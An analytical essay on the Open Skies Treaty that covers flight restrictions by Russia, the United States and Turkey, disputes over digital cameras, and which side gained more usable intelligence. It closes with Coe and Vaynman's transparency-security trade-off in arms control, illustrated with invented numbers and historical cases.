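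The Congressional Research Service instead attributes the lost season to the United States refusing to approve Russia's new digital cameras, and Arms Control Today's *Open Skies Treaty Flights Resume in 2019* attributes it to a dispute over observers on board the aircraft. The Georgian dispute is a more convincing explanation because Graef, Davis and BITS all give it, and it explains why everyone stopped flying. An argument about the cameras on a Russian aircraft would not have kept a Canadian crew from flying over Russia in their own. The United States dropped its objection to the cameras late in 2018, at about the time the members agreed on the new flights, which may be why the two disputes became confused.

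### Restrictions by the United States and Turkey

Other members also restricted flights. Under the treaty, a member's territory includes its islands, but the United States did not give Russia access to all of its island territories until 2016, fourteen years after the treaty took effect, despite repeated Russian requests. In February 2016, Turkey refused to let a Russian crew fly near its border with Syria, where Russian aircraft were fighting on the government's side. The Council on Foreign Relations lists this refusal alongside those by Georgia and Russia.

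Turkey had also kept Cyprus out of the treaty since 2002 because it does not recognize the Cypriot government's sovereignty. Greece insisted on putting Cyprus's membership on the commission's agenda and Turkey refused, so the commission's normal proceedings stopped from January 2011 to July 2013. This interruption was longer than any Russia caused in the commission, but it attracted far less attention in Washington.

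The United States responded to the Kaliningrad limit by limiting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii, home of the Pacific Fleet, and restricting flights over the missile interceptors at Fort Greely in Alaska. It also stopped providing overnight accommodation for Russian crews at two air bases. Reif and Bugos date the Hawaii and Alaska restrictions to 2016, but 2017 is more likely. In December of that year, The Moscow Times (2017) reported that they came after an American accusation in June that Russia was violating the treaty.

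American officials presented these steps as a response to Russia's behaviour, but the steps raise the same legal question. Hawaii is thousands of kilometres from the mainland, so Annex E calls for special procedures there. That gives the United States more latitude to restrict flights than Russia has over Kaliningrad, but the annex sets no separate distance limit for such remote territory. If the American restrictions were legal, it was probably because a state may sometimes suspend its obligations to another state to make that state comply, a defence Georgia could also have used.

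The Russian Foreign Ministry's comparison of Kaliningrad with Alaska is misleading, because Alaska is more than a hundred times the size. The ministry complained that Western crews could see 77 to 98% of Kaliningrad on one flight, while its own crews could see just 2.7% of Alaska. The treaty's original limit for a flight from Elmendorf airfield in Alaska was 3,000 kilometres. A crew that flew the full distance and photographed a strip 30 kilometres wide would cover about 90,000 square kilometres, or roughly 5% of the state. The American restriction may well have cut Russian coverage by half, but that coverage was already small.

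Russia retaliated by reducing the number of its air bases that American crews could use from 1 January 2018, but no regular missions flew that year.

Russian diplomats argued that the treaty was complicated and open to different interpretations. Mikhail Ulyanov, the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, called for a compromise on those grounds, according to MEMRI, a group that translates foreign media. Russia also ruled out unilateral concessions under pressure. But in September 2018 Andrea Thompson, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told senators that Russia had resolved one violation and might resolve another, though it would not address Kaliningrad.

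### From "concerns" to "violation"

The State Department reports to Congress every year on countries' compliance with arms control agreements. Graef found that the public versions from 2005 to 2017 never formally declared Russia "in violation" of the Open Skies Treaty, but expressed serious concerns or stated that Russia was failing to meet its obligations. The April 2018 report, the first that the Trump administration prepared entirely by itself, found Russia in violation, and the 2019 and 2020 reports repeated the finding. Good Authority dates the American finding to 2017, which fits the accusation of that June. The government had evidently concluded that Russia was in violation before it changed the wording of its annual report.

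Nothing Russia did in those months explains the change. The Kaliningrad limit was almost four years old and the Georgian corridor almost eight, while Russia had lifted its restrictions over Chechnya and for travelling officials. Graef reads the new wording as political, and the timing supports this. But the finding was reasonable, because a country that fails to meet its treaty obligations is violating the treaty in any ordinary sense of the word. Earlier administrations had been more tactful, and four years of fruitless talks about Kaliningrad would have been a fair reason to be blunter.

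The reports were also selective. The 2020 edition of the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* lists only Russia under Open Skies, although Georgia had been refusing Russian flights for eight years.

The United States never claimed that Russia had committed a "material breach" of the Open Skies Treaty, even when it announced its withdrawal in May 2020. Under treaty law, a material breach is a violation of a provision essential to a treaty's purpose, and it can entitle the other parties to suspend or end the treaty. The United States had accused Russia of one in 2019, when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned certain land-based missiles.

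The claim would have been difficult to defend, since the State Department acknowledged that the "vast majority" of flights took place without incident. America's allies agreed that Russia was at fault but did not think this was that serious. Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, described the Russian restrictions as inconsistent with the treaty, while the German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said that the difficulties did not justify leaving it. The United States did not need to prove a breach anyway, because any member may leave without giving a reason.

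## Did Russia gain more usable intelligence than the United States?

U.S. officials believed that Russia learned more from photographing the United States than the United States did from photographing Russia. They also believed that some of the pictures Russia took on flights that followed the treaty's rules would help it choose targets in a war.

The answer depends on how one measures the gain. The United States flew over Russia about three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, and it could obtain many times as many pictures. Russia probably gained more from each picture because its satellites were weaker. The pictures could have helped Russian planners choose targets, but no public evidence shows that they did, and satellite companies sold similar pictures. In the Ukraine crisis of 2014, the United States and its allies seem to have got more use out of the flights than Russia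 did.

### The American complaint

In February 2015 Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee that he was "very concerned" about how the treaty now worked. He wanted to explain why in a closed hearing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"* (2015). He said more at a public hearing on 2 March 2016, transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *World Wide Threats* (2017), where he compared the old film cameras to Polaroids and the new digital ones to high-definition video. He said digital processing gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence on critical infrastructure, bases, ports, all of our facilities."

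Foundational intelligence is the basic reference material that armed forces keep on places they might attack or defend, such as the layout of a port or the position of its fuel tanks. Stewart was therefore not saying that Russia had discovered secrets. A planner needs to know which building at a large power station holds the turbines, as well as where the station is, and sharp, recent pictures of hundreds of such sites would save a lot of work.

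Admiral Cecil Haney, the head of Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, wrote to Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama in 2016 that the treaty had become "a critical component of Russia's intelligence collection capability directed at the United States", according to the Washington Free Beacon. He was milder at a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 24 February 2016, where he said that he worried about any country learning more about American infrastructure but respected the treaty and the openness it gave to its other members. A year earlier, he had told Congress that the flights affected his command no more than they had since 2002.

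These statements don't quite contradict each other, since flights can be valuable to Russia without doing much harm to American nuclear forces. But they make it hard to treat the letter as Haney's whole opinion.

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made the most serious accusation when he announced the American withdrawal on 21 May 2020. He said Russia "appears to use" Open Skies pictures to support a new doctrine of striking critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision-guided conventional weapons (Defense One, 2020). These non-nuclear missiles can hit a particular building. A nuclear warhead would destroy a power station wherever it landed on the site, but a conventional missile has to hit the right part. Russia had few such missiles when it signed the treaty, so pictures of American infrastructure may have become more useful to it even though the cameras were no sharper.

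Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state who conceded that this was not a violation, explained his reasoning at a briefing the same day. The Cipher Brief's *The Problem(s) with the Administration's Approach to Arms Control and Open Skies* quotes him as saying that any member could photograph civilian infrastructure, but that using the pictures for "offensive military targeting" was "nonetheless problematic". He could have gone further, since members may use the pictures only for the treaty's purposes, which do not include planning missile strikes. Perhaps he did not because he would have had to prove what Russian planners did with the pictures.

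All the American statements that day were hedged in a similar way. Pompeo said Russia "appears" to use the pictures for targeting, Ford said it "may" be doing so, and the Pentagon said it "may use" the treaty for this purpose, according to *Trump's decision to withdraw from Open Skies Treaty reveals yet another deep partisan divide* in the Washington Examiner. Officials often hedge to protect a source, but the wording would also fit if they had inferred the targeting from the routes Russia chose for its flights.

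The Russian Foreign Ministry did not directly deny the accusation. It replied that Russia had always kept to the treaty, that the United States had itself insisted on opening every member's whole territory, and that American crews also photographed civilian infrastructure in Russia.

### What digital cameras changed

Stewart's comparison with Polaroids is misleading about sharpness, because the 30-centimetre resolution limit applies to digital cameras too. Graef found the 2016 warnings surprising because neither this limit nor the flight-planning rules had changed since 2002.

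But digital cameras did have other advantages over film. The film was black and white, while the new Russian sensor recorded red, green, blue and near-infrared light, according to Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Near-infrared light, which is invisible to the eye, can reveal camouflage because living plants reflect it strongly and many green paints do not. A digital camera can also take far more pictures on one flight than a film camera, and a computer can compare them with last year's without anyone scanning negatives.

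General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, warned in a written answer to Congress that Russia could keep the raw data from a flight and later use a computer to bring out more detail than the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists published his answer.

Software can remove some of the blur from a picture. It can also combine overlapping pictures, which sample the ground at slightly different points, to show smaller objects than any single picture does. It cannot recover detail that the lens failed to capture. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry, other members' inspectors check the software that turns the raw data into the shared pictures. That check would catch a dishonest conversion program, but it would not detect later processing of Russia's own copy. Rand wrote only that the cameras "could potentially" allow such enhancement, and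 did not accuse Russia of having done it.

The United States could delay new cameras because every member had to approve them. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry, the idea of using digital cameras came from the Americans. But in September 2013, when specialists from dozens of countries inspected a Russian An-30B aircraft with digital cameras, only the Americans refused to approve it. The ministry complains that they gave no reason.

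The head of the US military command in Europe had apparently opposed Russia's request to use the cameras. When Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama asked about this in 2015, Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, did not deny it but said that other measures would ease the specific concerns. In April 2014, another Mike Rogers, the Michigan congressman who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, had urged President Barack Obama to reject the cameras (House Intelligence Committee, *HPSCI Chairman Mike Rogers Urges President Obama to Reject President Putin's Attempt*, 2014). The United States approved the aircraft eight months after the inspection.

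The argument began again on 22 February 2016, when Russia submitted technical data for a digital camera on a larger aircraft, the Tu-154 (Defense News, *Pentagon Official Decries Russian Flights Over US*, 2016). Stewart testified nine days later. Rand pointed out that Russia was already using the same system on flights over Europe. In 2018 the United States again held up Russia's newest cameras for about two weeks before giving way (Péczeli, *Five reasons why the US should not withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty*, 2019). Senator Tom Cotton, a leading opponent of the treaty, defended the refusal and said the treaty "favors Russia", Business Insider reported.

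These approvals are some evidence that the American government did not consider the cameras very dangerous, because it could have kept rejecting them. The evidence is not strong, though, because a camera that passed the tests was hard to reject openly, and Russia could have vetoed the next American camera in return.

The United States could have had digital cameras too. Krepon writes that the government ordered the upgrade in 2012, but the Pentagon did not ask companies for proposals until 2015 and had still not chosen one in March 2016. The cost was perhaps $45 million, very little for the Pentagon. Stewart himself acknowledged that "we both can use the same techniques." According to the Russian Foreign Ministry, the Americans had fitted digital cameras to their aircraft by 2020 but had postponed certification indefinitely. Russia had better equipment for several years mainly because the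 Pentagon gave the flights a low priority.

### Who flew more?

The most complete public figures come from Graef and his colleague Moritz Kütt, who obtained data from a source in NATO on every flight between 2002 and 2019. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *What the United States loses by quitting the Open Skies treaty*, a reprinted article from 2020, describes their results. The table combines these results with Péczeli's figures for flights between the United States and Russia.

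| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| American flights over Russia | 196 | 2002–2016 |
| Russian flights over the United States | 71 | 2002–2016 |
| Flights over Russia by American allies | More than 500 | 2002–2019 |
| Flights on American OC-135B aircraft | 112, about half of them shared with allies | 2002–2019 |
| Share of all flights that crossed European states, including Russia | About 94% | 2002–2019 |
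| Share of Russia's flights that crossed Europe and Canada | More than 87% | As of 2020 |

The first two figures give a ratio of 2.8 to 1, which supporters of the treaty usually rounded to three to one. The Russian Foreign Ministry puts it at about two to one. Some of the difference may come from how each side counts joint flights. The American aircraft, the OC-135B, made only 112 flights in a longer period, so at least 84 of the 196 American flights must have been on an ally's aircraft or a Russian one, unless the two sources count flights differently.

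By this measure the United States clearly gained more, but only because the two countries used their equal rights differently. Russia made seven of every eight flights over Europe and Canada, and about five a year over the United States. That seems a strange choice if flights over the United States were as critical to Russian intelligence as Haney wrote.

Dams and refineries do not move, so a planner does not need many flights to photograph them. Suppose that each of Russia's 71 flights photographed a strip 4,000 kilometres long and 20 kilometres wide, with no overlap. Together they would have covered about 5.7 million square kilometres, more than half the area of the United States. In practice, some strips would have overlapped and clouds would have hidden some of the ground. Even so, 15 years of flights could have produced a fairly full set of pictures of the most important places.

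The United States never flew even half of the 42 missions a year it could have flown over the other members. It planned a record 21 for 2020. That February, Vayl Oxford, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, told Congress that every mission had become more strategically valuable. The coronavirus pandemic stopped the flights in March, and in May the government announced that it was leaving the treaty.

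### Who received more pictures?

The gap is wider for pictures than for flights, because any member could buy copies of the pictures from any flight. The United States could add its allies' pictures of Russia to its own. Russia had no equivalent source of pictures of the United States, since NATO members did not fly over one another. The Russian Foreign Ministry cited this in its own complaint about unequal gains.

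The allies' 500 flights and the 196 American ones add up to about 700 flights over Russia, compared with 71 over the United States. This probably overstates the difference, because the total may count some joint missions twice and the allied figure covers a few more years. But even with the Russian Foreign Ministry's lower total of just over 500 missions, and about 80 Russian flights over the United States by 2020, the ratio would be more than six to one.

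Russia covers about 17 million square kilometres and the United States about 10 million. Relative to area, foreign crews still flew over Russia more than three times as often as Russian crews flew over the United States.

These figures show the imagery the United States could have obtained, not the copies it ordered. They also compare a whole alliance with one country. Russia was allowed nearly as many flights over NATO members as they were allowed over Russia, and it photographed European bases, ports and railways on hundreds of flights. Judged across NATO as a whole, the exchange was therefore roughly balanced. Pompeo's accusation covered Europe as well as the United States, so this alliance-wide comparison is at least as relevant as the more lopsided one.

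The United States also received a copy of every picture Russia took on its Open Skies flights over the country. In the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Russia Uses Open Skies Treaty to Identify Bombing Targets, U.S. Tells NATO*, Alexandra Bell, who had worked on arms control in the Obama administration, pointed out that this let the Americans see how Russia monitored their infrastructure. Russian satellites reveal much less, because they pass over nearly everything and nobody outside Russia can see which pictures its analysts keep. If Russian crews kept returning to the same electrical substations, American officials could at least protect those sites better.

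### What did each picture add?

The American complaint is much stronger when the pictures are judged by what they added to each government's knowledge rather than by their number. At Stewart's hearing, Representative Mike Turner argued that Russia got more from the treaty because American satellites already took sharper pictures than the aircraft did. Stewart agreed that Russia had a "significant advantage". Russian officials had hoped for such a gain before Russia ratified the treaty.

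American officials sometimes exaggerated how little the United States gained. *Trump Officials Threaten Open Skies Treaty* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that in November 2019 they told NATO allies that the treaty endangered American security and that the United States got nothing out of it. But a former senior official told Reif and Bugos that the flights had photographed Russian railway lines, which helped analysts work out how Russia could move troops and even nuclear warheads. The official said the flights had also covered the nuclear test site at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, and given inspectors an early look at places they would visit under nuclear arms treaties.

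The official explained that some infrastructure is hard to photograph in a single satellite pass. A satellite may need many passes, in different weather, to cover a railway that runs across its orbital path. An aircraft can follow most of the line in one afternoon and, as the Russian Foreign Ministry pointed out, fly under clouds. But American pipelines and power lines are also long and thin. If flights showed the Americans details of Russian railways that the best satellites in the world had missed, they could surely show Russia something about the American power grid.

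How much Russia learned from the flights is harder to determine. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's submarine missile programmes, received the same written question from Congress as Rand and gave nearly the opposite answer. He wrote that the flights were not a significant concern for American nuclear forces and that what Russia learned was "of only incremental value" beside its other sources. Their jobs may explain part of the disagreement, since Rand's missiles and bombers sat at fixed bases that an aircraft could photograph, while many of Benedict's missiles were under the sea.

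Benedict also wrote that commercial satellite pictures were about as sharp as those taken under the treaty. That is roughly right, but the aircraft may still have taken somewhat sharper pictures, because the 25 centimetres that satellite companies advertised was probably the width of a pixel rather than the smallest visible gap.

Commercial satellites must have reduced the flights' value to Russia. A buyer could order pictures of almost any American port without giving 72 hours' notice, carrying American officials on board or handing the Pentagon a copy. These pictures had become much sharper since 2002. The flights' added value over commercial images was therefore probably falling as American officials grew more worried about them, although Russia's better cameras tended to raise it.

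In 1993 the Senate intelligence committee considered this risk and concluded that the flights would probably expose "little or no sensitive defense information". It based this on the limits on image resolution and the delay between the crew submitting its flight plan and taking off. Graef argues that little has changed since. This seems right for secrets, but Stewart and Pompeo were mostly worried about infrastructure that was never secret and cannot be hidden, which the committee's conclusion does not really cover.

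Russia probably gained more per picture than the United States. Péczeli, who worked at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, disagrees, arguing that neither country could learn anything from the flights that it could not learn from its satellites. This may well be true of any single site, but satellites have limited time over each country, and each site photographed by an aircraft frees some of that time for other sites. That extra time is worth more to a country with fewer satellites.

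### Would the pictures help in an attack?

Graef calls it "far-fetched" that Russia would get valuable targeting information from pictures of such limited sharpness. That may be too dismissive, because the pictures and the flight data recorded with them could help a missile planner. An analyst who can tell a tank from a truck can certainly tell a turbine hall from an office building, and could spot a large transformer, which is several metres long. The aircraft also recorded their position and height, which makes it easier to work out the coordinates of objects in the pictures.

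It is much less clear that a military planner would need images from the flights. The day Pompeo accused Russia of using the flights for targeting, Marshall Billingslea, President Donald Trump's arms control envoy, said that anyone could download commercial pictures "in a matter of seconds". He meant that the United States no longer needed the flights, but critics replied that, if so, Russia did not need them either.

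The two American arguments can both be true, since a source that is useless to the country with the best satellites may still help a country with worse ones. But Billingslea was talking about commercial pictures, which Russia could also obtain. To show that the flights mattered for targeting, American officials needed to identify something that Russia learned from them and could not have bought, looked up or photographed from space, but they never did so publicly.

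The flights would also have been useful only before a war. Russia could hardly have continued them while attacking the United States with missiles, so the images could not have helped it track moving forces or assess damage during the war. At most, they gave its planners better information to start from. That could have some value for a country preparing to strike hundreds of fixed sites, but much less than the phrase "critical component" suggests.

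### The flights around Ukraine

Governments can also use pictures to persuade each other during a crisis, and the treaty helped the Americans do this in a way that their better satellites could not. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Ukrainian and Western governments warned that Russian forces were massing near Ukraine's border. Treaty members flew 19 missions over the area that summer, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry.

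In a 2018 letter quoted by Péczeli, Trump's first defence secretary, Jim Mattis, told Senator Deb Fischer that pictures from the flights had been "a key visual aid" when American officials discussed the crisis with allies and with Russia. He concluded that the treaty served American interests. Mattis ran the Pentagon and could read its secret assessments of the Russian flights, so his support deserves at least as much weight as Stewart's warning.

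American satellites took sharper pictures, but American officials often could not share them. A satellite picture can reveal the satellite's capabilities, so officials have to reduce its quality and clear it for release, and the country receiving it may have its own rules for handling secrets. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, warned that this takes time. He also expected governments to dismiss commercial pictures as doctored or biased. Open Skies pictures were unclassified, and Russia could not easily call them fake because its officials were on the aircraft and received copies.

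Admiral Charles Richard, who took over Strategic Command in 2019, said at his confirmation hearing that pictures from Open Skies flights could provide "indisputable evidence" without exposing American intelligence methods. That was too optimistic, because the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the flights. Péczeli writes that the flights revealed facts that undermined Russian disinformation. The Russian Foreign Ministry says the same flights "convincingly proved" that there had been no build-up. In 2020 the Pentagon complained that Russia was using the treaty to support propaganda about its aggression against its neighbours.

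A flight can find tanks in a field, but it cannot easily rule them out across a region, because the crew photograph a limited strip, the host knows the route a day ahead, and vehicles can be hidden under trees. Regular Russian troops were fighting inside Ukraine by late August 2014, so the ministry's conclusion is hard to accept even if some of the flights found nothing.

The United States shared the benefits widely. In 2015 its partners on flights over Russia included Ukraine, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey, Romania and the Czech Republic, according to Krepon. Defense News' *Top Dems warn Trump against US pullout of Open Skies Treaty* adds that the flights gave Ukraine and other neighbours of Russia images they may not have had the satellites to take themselves.

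The flights added a lot to what most of these countries could otherwise learn. George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, called them the countries' "only means" of easing their fears with timely aerial images. The German foreign policy institute SWP (2020) also argued that satellites could not replace the flights, because few countries have satellites and allies in tense regions need to see for themselves.

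A head of military intelligence would naturally compare what Russia learned with what the United States learned, and would not count an Estonian officer's view of a Russian base as an American gain. But the United States had promised to defend Estonia, and it needed its allies to agree about what Russia was doing. Graef argues that for Washington the treaty was always more about leading its allies than about collecting intelligence. If so, comparing what the two countries learned leaves out the main American benefit.

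### What remains secret

Nobody outside the two governments can determine how much the flights helped Russian targeting, because the Russian files and the American estimates of their contents are secret. An answer would require comparing what Russian planners knew about a site, such as a substation in Ohio, before and after an aircraft photographed it, and knowing what Russian satellites could have shown them instead.

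Congress tried to make some of this public. After the March 2016 hearing, Representative John Garamendi asked Stewart in writing how much sharing the pictures reduced the threat from Russia's new camera. Stewart's answer is classified. The measures meant to ease the European commander's concerns in 2014 are also in a classified letter. Ford said in 2020 that he was "not at liberty" to explain why the government suspected Russia of using the pictures for targeting. Even Cotton and Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to leave the treaty, called for declassification in their October 2019 proposal, according to the Office of Rep. Jimmy Panetta.

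More openness might not have ended the argument, because people with access to secret information also disagreed. Stewart and Rand thought the flights gave Russia a serious advantage, while Benedict and Mattis did not think the danger outweighed the benefits. Rose Gottemoeller of the State Department told Congress in December 2015 that the government had concluded the treaty did not pose such risks to national security. NATO also objected when American officials raised the targeting claim in 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, although the European allies had their own reasons for wanting the flights to continue.

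## Why can an equal exchange of information still leave one side feeling less safe?

The United States and Russia had equal rights to fly over each other, with the same limit on how sharp their cameras could be, yet many American officials thought the exchange made their country less safe. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a theory that helps explain this. It argues that governments rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though both sides would save money, because information that shows compliance can also show a rival how to attack. This is the transparency-security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a government could prove its good faith by letting its rival look everywhere.

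### Two requirements for a deal

Coe and Vaynman model a dispute between an observer state and an observed state that might arm. In each round, the observer attacks, builds up its own forces, or offers a settlement. The observed state decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept any offer. If it accepts, it can still arm in secret. Monitoring makes the observer more likely to detect this, but may also help the observer win a war.

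They assume that the observed party would arm without a deal, that monitoring costs nothing, and that the observer may miss secret arming but never raises a false alarm. They also assume that both sides know all the odds and payoffs.

In a deal, the observed party promises not to arm and the observer offers better terms in return. Secret arming does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

| Symbol | Meaning |
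|---|---|
| τ | The chance that the observer notices an attempt to arm |
| λ | The chance that one round of secret arming succeeds |
| k | The cost of that round |
| G | How much better off the observed party is if arming succeeds than if the observer punishes it |
| S | What the deal saves the two sides together |
| δ | How much the next round matters compared with this one |

The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose. The observer withdraws its better terms if the arming succeeds, because everyone then knows about the new weapons, or if the arming fails but the observer notices the attempt. The right side is what a cheat can expect to gain, minus the cost. A higher τ raises only the left side, so there is a minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

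If satellites and spies already provide the minimum transparency a deal needs, the two states can make one without inspections. Otherwise the observed state has to open up, which also increases what the observer could gain by attacking or arming. The security requirement limits how much transparency is acceptable. What the observer could gain by exploiting its knowledge, plus what the observed state could gain by shutting out the monitors and arming, must not exceed the total value of staying at peace. A deal is possible only if the minimum transparency it needs is within that limit.

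One surprising result is that if monitoring revealed cheating but nothing else of military use, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. They could agree on monitoring close enough to catch cheating almost at once.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a limit on missiles would save the observed party $30 billion. Secretly building more missiles would be worth another $45 billion if nobody noticed. If the observer did notice, the deal would end and the observed party would lose its $30 billion. With a chance *p* of detection, cheating does not pay when

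*p* × 30 ≥ (1 − *p*) × 45

This holds once *p* reaches 60%. Satellites alone would catch only 20% of cheating, so inspectors have to visit the missile factory. How much else they learn depends on what the factory makes.

| | Factory makes only missiles | Factory also makes secret weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Detection needed | 60% | 60% |
| Security loss for each 10 points of detection above 20% | $5 billion | $10 billion |
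| Security loss at 60% detection | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| Highest detection at which the loss stays within $30 billion | 80% | 50% |
| Possible deal | Anywhere from 60% to 80% | None |

The security loss is a simplified stand-in for whatever the observer might do with the information. The full model shows when the observer would rather attack or arm than keep to the deal. Better satellites could make the deal in the right-hand column workable, because if they caught 60% of cheating on their own, nobody would need to enter the factory.

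Suppose two countries each have 100 important sites, and each may photograph 40 of the other's, chosen at random. Country A already has good satellite pictures of 90 of B's sites, while B has good pictures of only 50 of A's. On average, A gets pictures of 4 sites it had not seen properly, and B gets pictures of 20. Extra flights help A only a little, because even if it photographed all 100 sites, only 10 would be new to it. The larger number of American flights therefore could not settle the argument about who gained more.

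The same rules can favour the other country if the two sides start with different knowledge. If A had good pictures of only 30 sites and B of 80, A would get pictures of 28 new sites and B of 8. This is closer to the situation in 1955, when the Americans had no satellites and the Soviets could learn a lot about the United States from its newspapers.

The CIA made a similar comparison in 1951, when it studied a possible exchange of inspections with the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman describe the study in their paper's online appendix. The CIA's analysts considered how much each side already knew, how open each society was and what new technology was coming. They expected the Soviets, who had little intelligence about atomic research, to "gain heavily" from detailed inspections of it. The Americans would gain more general information about the Soviet Union because it was so closed.

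The appendix includes a version of the model in which both states can arm and monitor each other. The risks do not cancel out in this version, because either state could close its own territory and then attack using what it had learned. A deal fails if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. American intelligence could not provide it, since Iraq had hidden much of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Convincing inspections would have had to include Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was meanwhile helping his domestic opponents, and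 the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings show that he and his officials worried about what the inspectors would reveal about the regime's security. The recordings are good evidence that the trade-off shaped Iraq's behaviour, but weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's further claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without it, because the United States had also wanted to remove Saddam.

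Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspections. The British government opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. It even worried about what France, a friendly country, would learn. Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and the "bareness of the cupboard", as the head of the navy put it, would have made that promise look empty.

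The Americans and Soviets failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear forces in 1964, when it would have required inspections. Satellites later made it possible to count missile silos and submarines from space. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) then succeeded by limiting these launchers instead of the missiles inside them. Coe and Vaynman also cite the Soviets' rejection of the flights Eisenhower proposed in 1955 as an example of the trade-off.

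The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 included inspections because the missiles it covered were mobile and hard to follow from space. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. American officials then realized they could not accept such inspections at their own weapons plants, so American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the gate of one Soviet missile factory. It measured part of each missile inside its canister, which was enough to tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 without revealing much else. Soviet officials later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

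With that treaty, it is harder to tell how much the scanner contributed and how much the new leadership did, because Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds of talks. His ministers decided that the generals opposed inspections mainly to hide how disorganized their forces were.

Coe and Vaynman point out that these three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but not that the trade-off caused the spending. They found officials who worried about exposure in all three periods, but those officials often had other reasons to refuse a deal.

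### Vaynman's three factors and Open Skies

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, asks how new technology changes the trade-off, and identifies three factors:

- **Unilateral monitoring** is what a state can observe without the other's consent.
- **Demonstrable control** is the ability to limit what a monitoring tool collects and to prove that limit to the observed party.
- **Concealment** is the observed party's ability to hide things, whether violations or unrelated secrets.

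Some Americans worried more about Russian flights as commercial satellites improved, when they might have been expected to worry less. Better unilateral monitoring usually makes agreements easier, because states need less access to each other's territory. It also makes access less risky, because the location of a base is no longer a secret if anyone can buy a satellite picture of it.

Open Skies was effective at letting the host verify limits on what inspectors could collect. Such limits are hard to enforce on human inspectors, because nobody can stop them from looking around or check what they remember. Vaynman mentions a case in which metal filings from the floor of an American aircraft plant gave the Soviet Union useful information about materials. An Open Skies camera could be used only above a minimum height, which foreign specialists had tested, and the host's own monitors were on board.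 Canfil (2020), in *The U.S. Will Exit the Open Skies Treaty and It's Unclear Why*, calls the treaty remarkable for overcoming the objections to intrusive inspection that had blocked so many Cold War agreements.

But these controls limited only what the camera collected, and did not cover how people used the pictures. Vaynman acknowledges that such controls cannot help when the same information reassures one side and endangers the other. A photograph of a railway junction can show that no troops are gathering there, but it can also show an enemy where to aim a missile.

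Vaynman adds that old, familiar equipment can be reassuring because both sides understand what it can do. Digital cameras may have caused so much trouble partly because it was harder to know what someone could later do with the data.

The treaty's notice before each flight gave the host country time to hide an aircraft, but it did little to protect the ports and power stations that most worried American officials. The host could also verify exactly what the cameras were able to capture, which made it easier to conceal things from them.

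### Why the quarrel came anyway

One explanation is that governments became better at processing the pictures they collected. Vaynman expects artificial intelligence to make this problem worse, because the observed party can no longer tell which harmless-looking detail will reveal something sensitive when combined with others. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that a government has to consider what future software might find in data stored today. The American complaints about digital cameras fit this explanation.

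An explanation based on software does not fit the rest of the American case as well. Ports and power stations were easy to see on film without software. The United States also received copies of the Russian pictures, so its analysts could have run similar software on them to see what they revealed.

Canfil argues that better Russian cameras gave all members the same advantage because they could all get the pictures. But the same picture does not add equally to what each country knows. When the Americans got a copy of a Russian photograph of Ohio, they learned what Russia had seen, but probably nothing new about Ohio.

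Worsening political relations better explain the timing. Information about a power station is more worrying if the government that holds it seems likely to attack. A month after Russia annexed Crimea, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee urged Obama to reject the digital cameras. However, the new cameras were already under discussion, so the date alone does not show whether the cameras or the worsening relations mattered more.

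Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that rivals are more likely to sign agreements with strong monitoring when they are unsure about each other's intentions. A government that is 90% certain its rival would cheat will not bother to negotiate, but if political upheaval in the rival country brings that figure closer to 50%, a closely monitored agreement becomes worth the risk. The Soviet Union between 1989 and 1991 fits this description well. By 2016, many American officials had little doubt left about Russia's intentions.

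However, the book is about why states sign agreements, not why they leave them. Hostility alone also cannot explain why Estonia and Lithuania, which border Russia and had more reason to fear it, were still flying missions over Kaliningrad in 2020.

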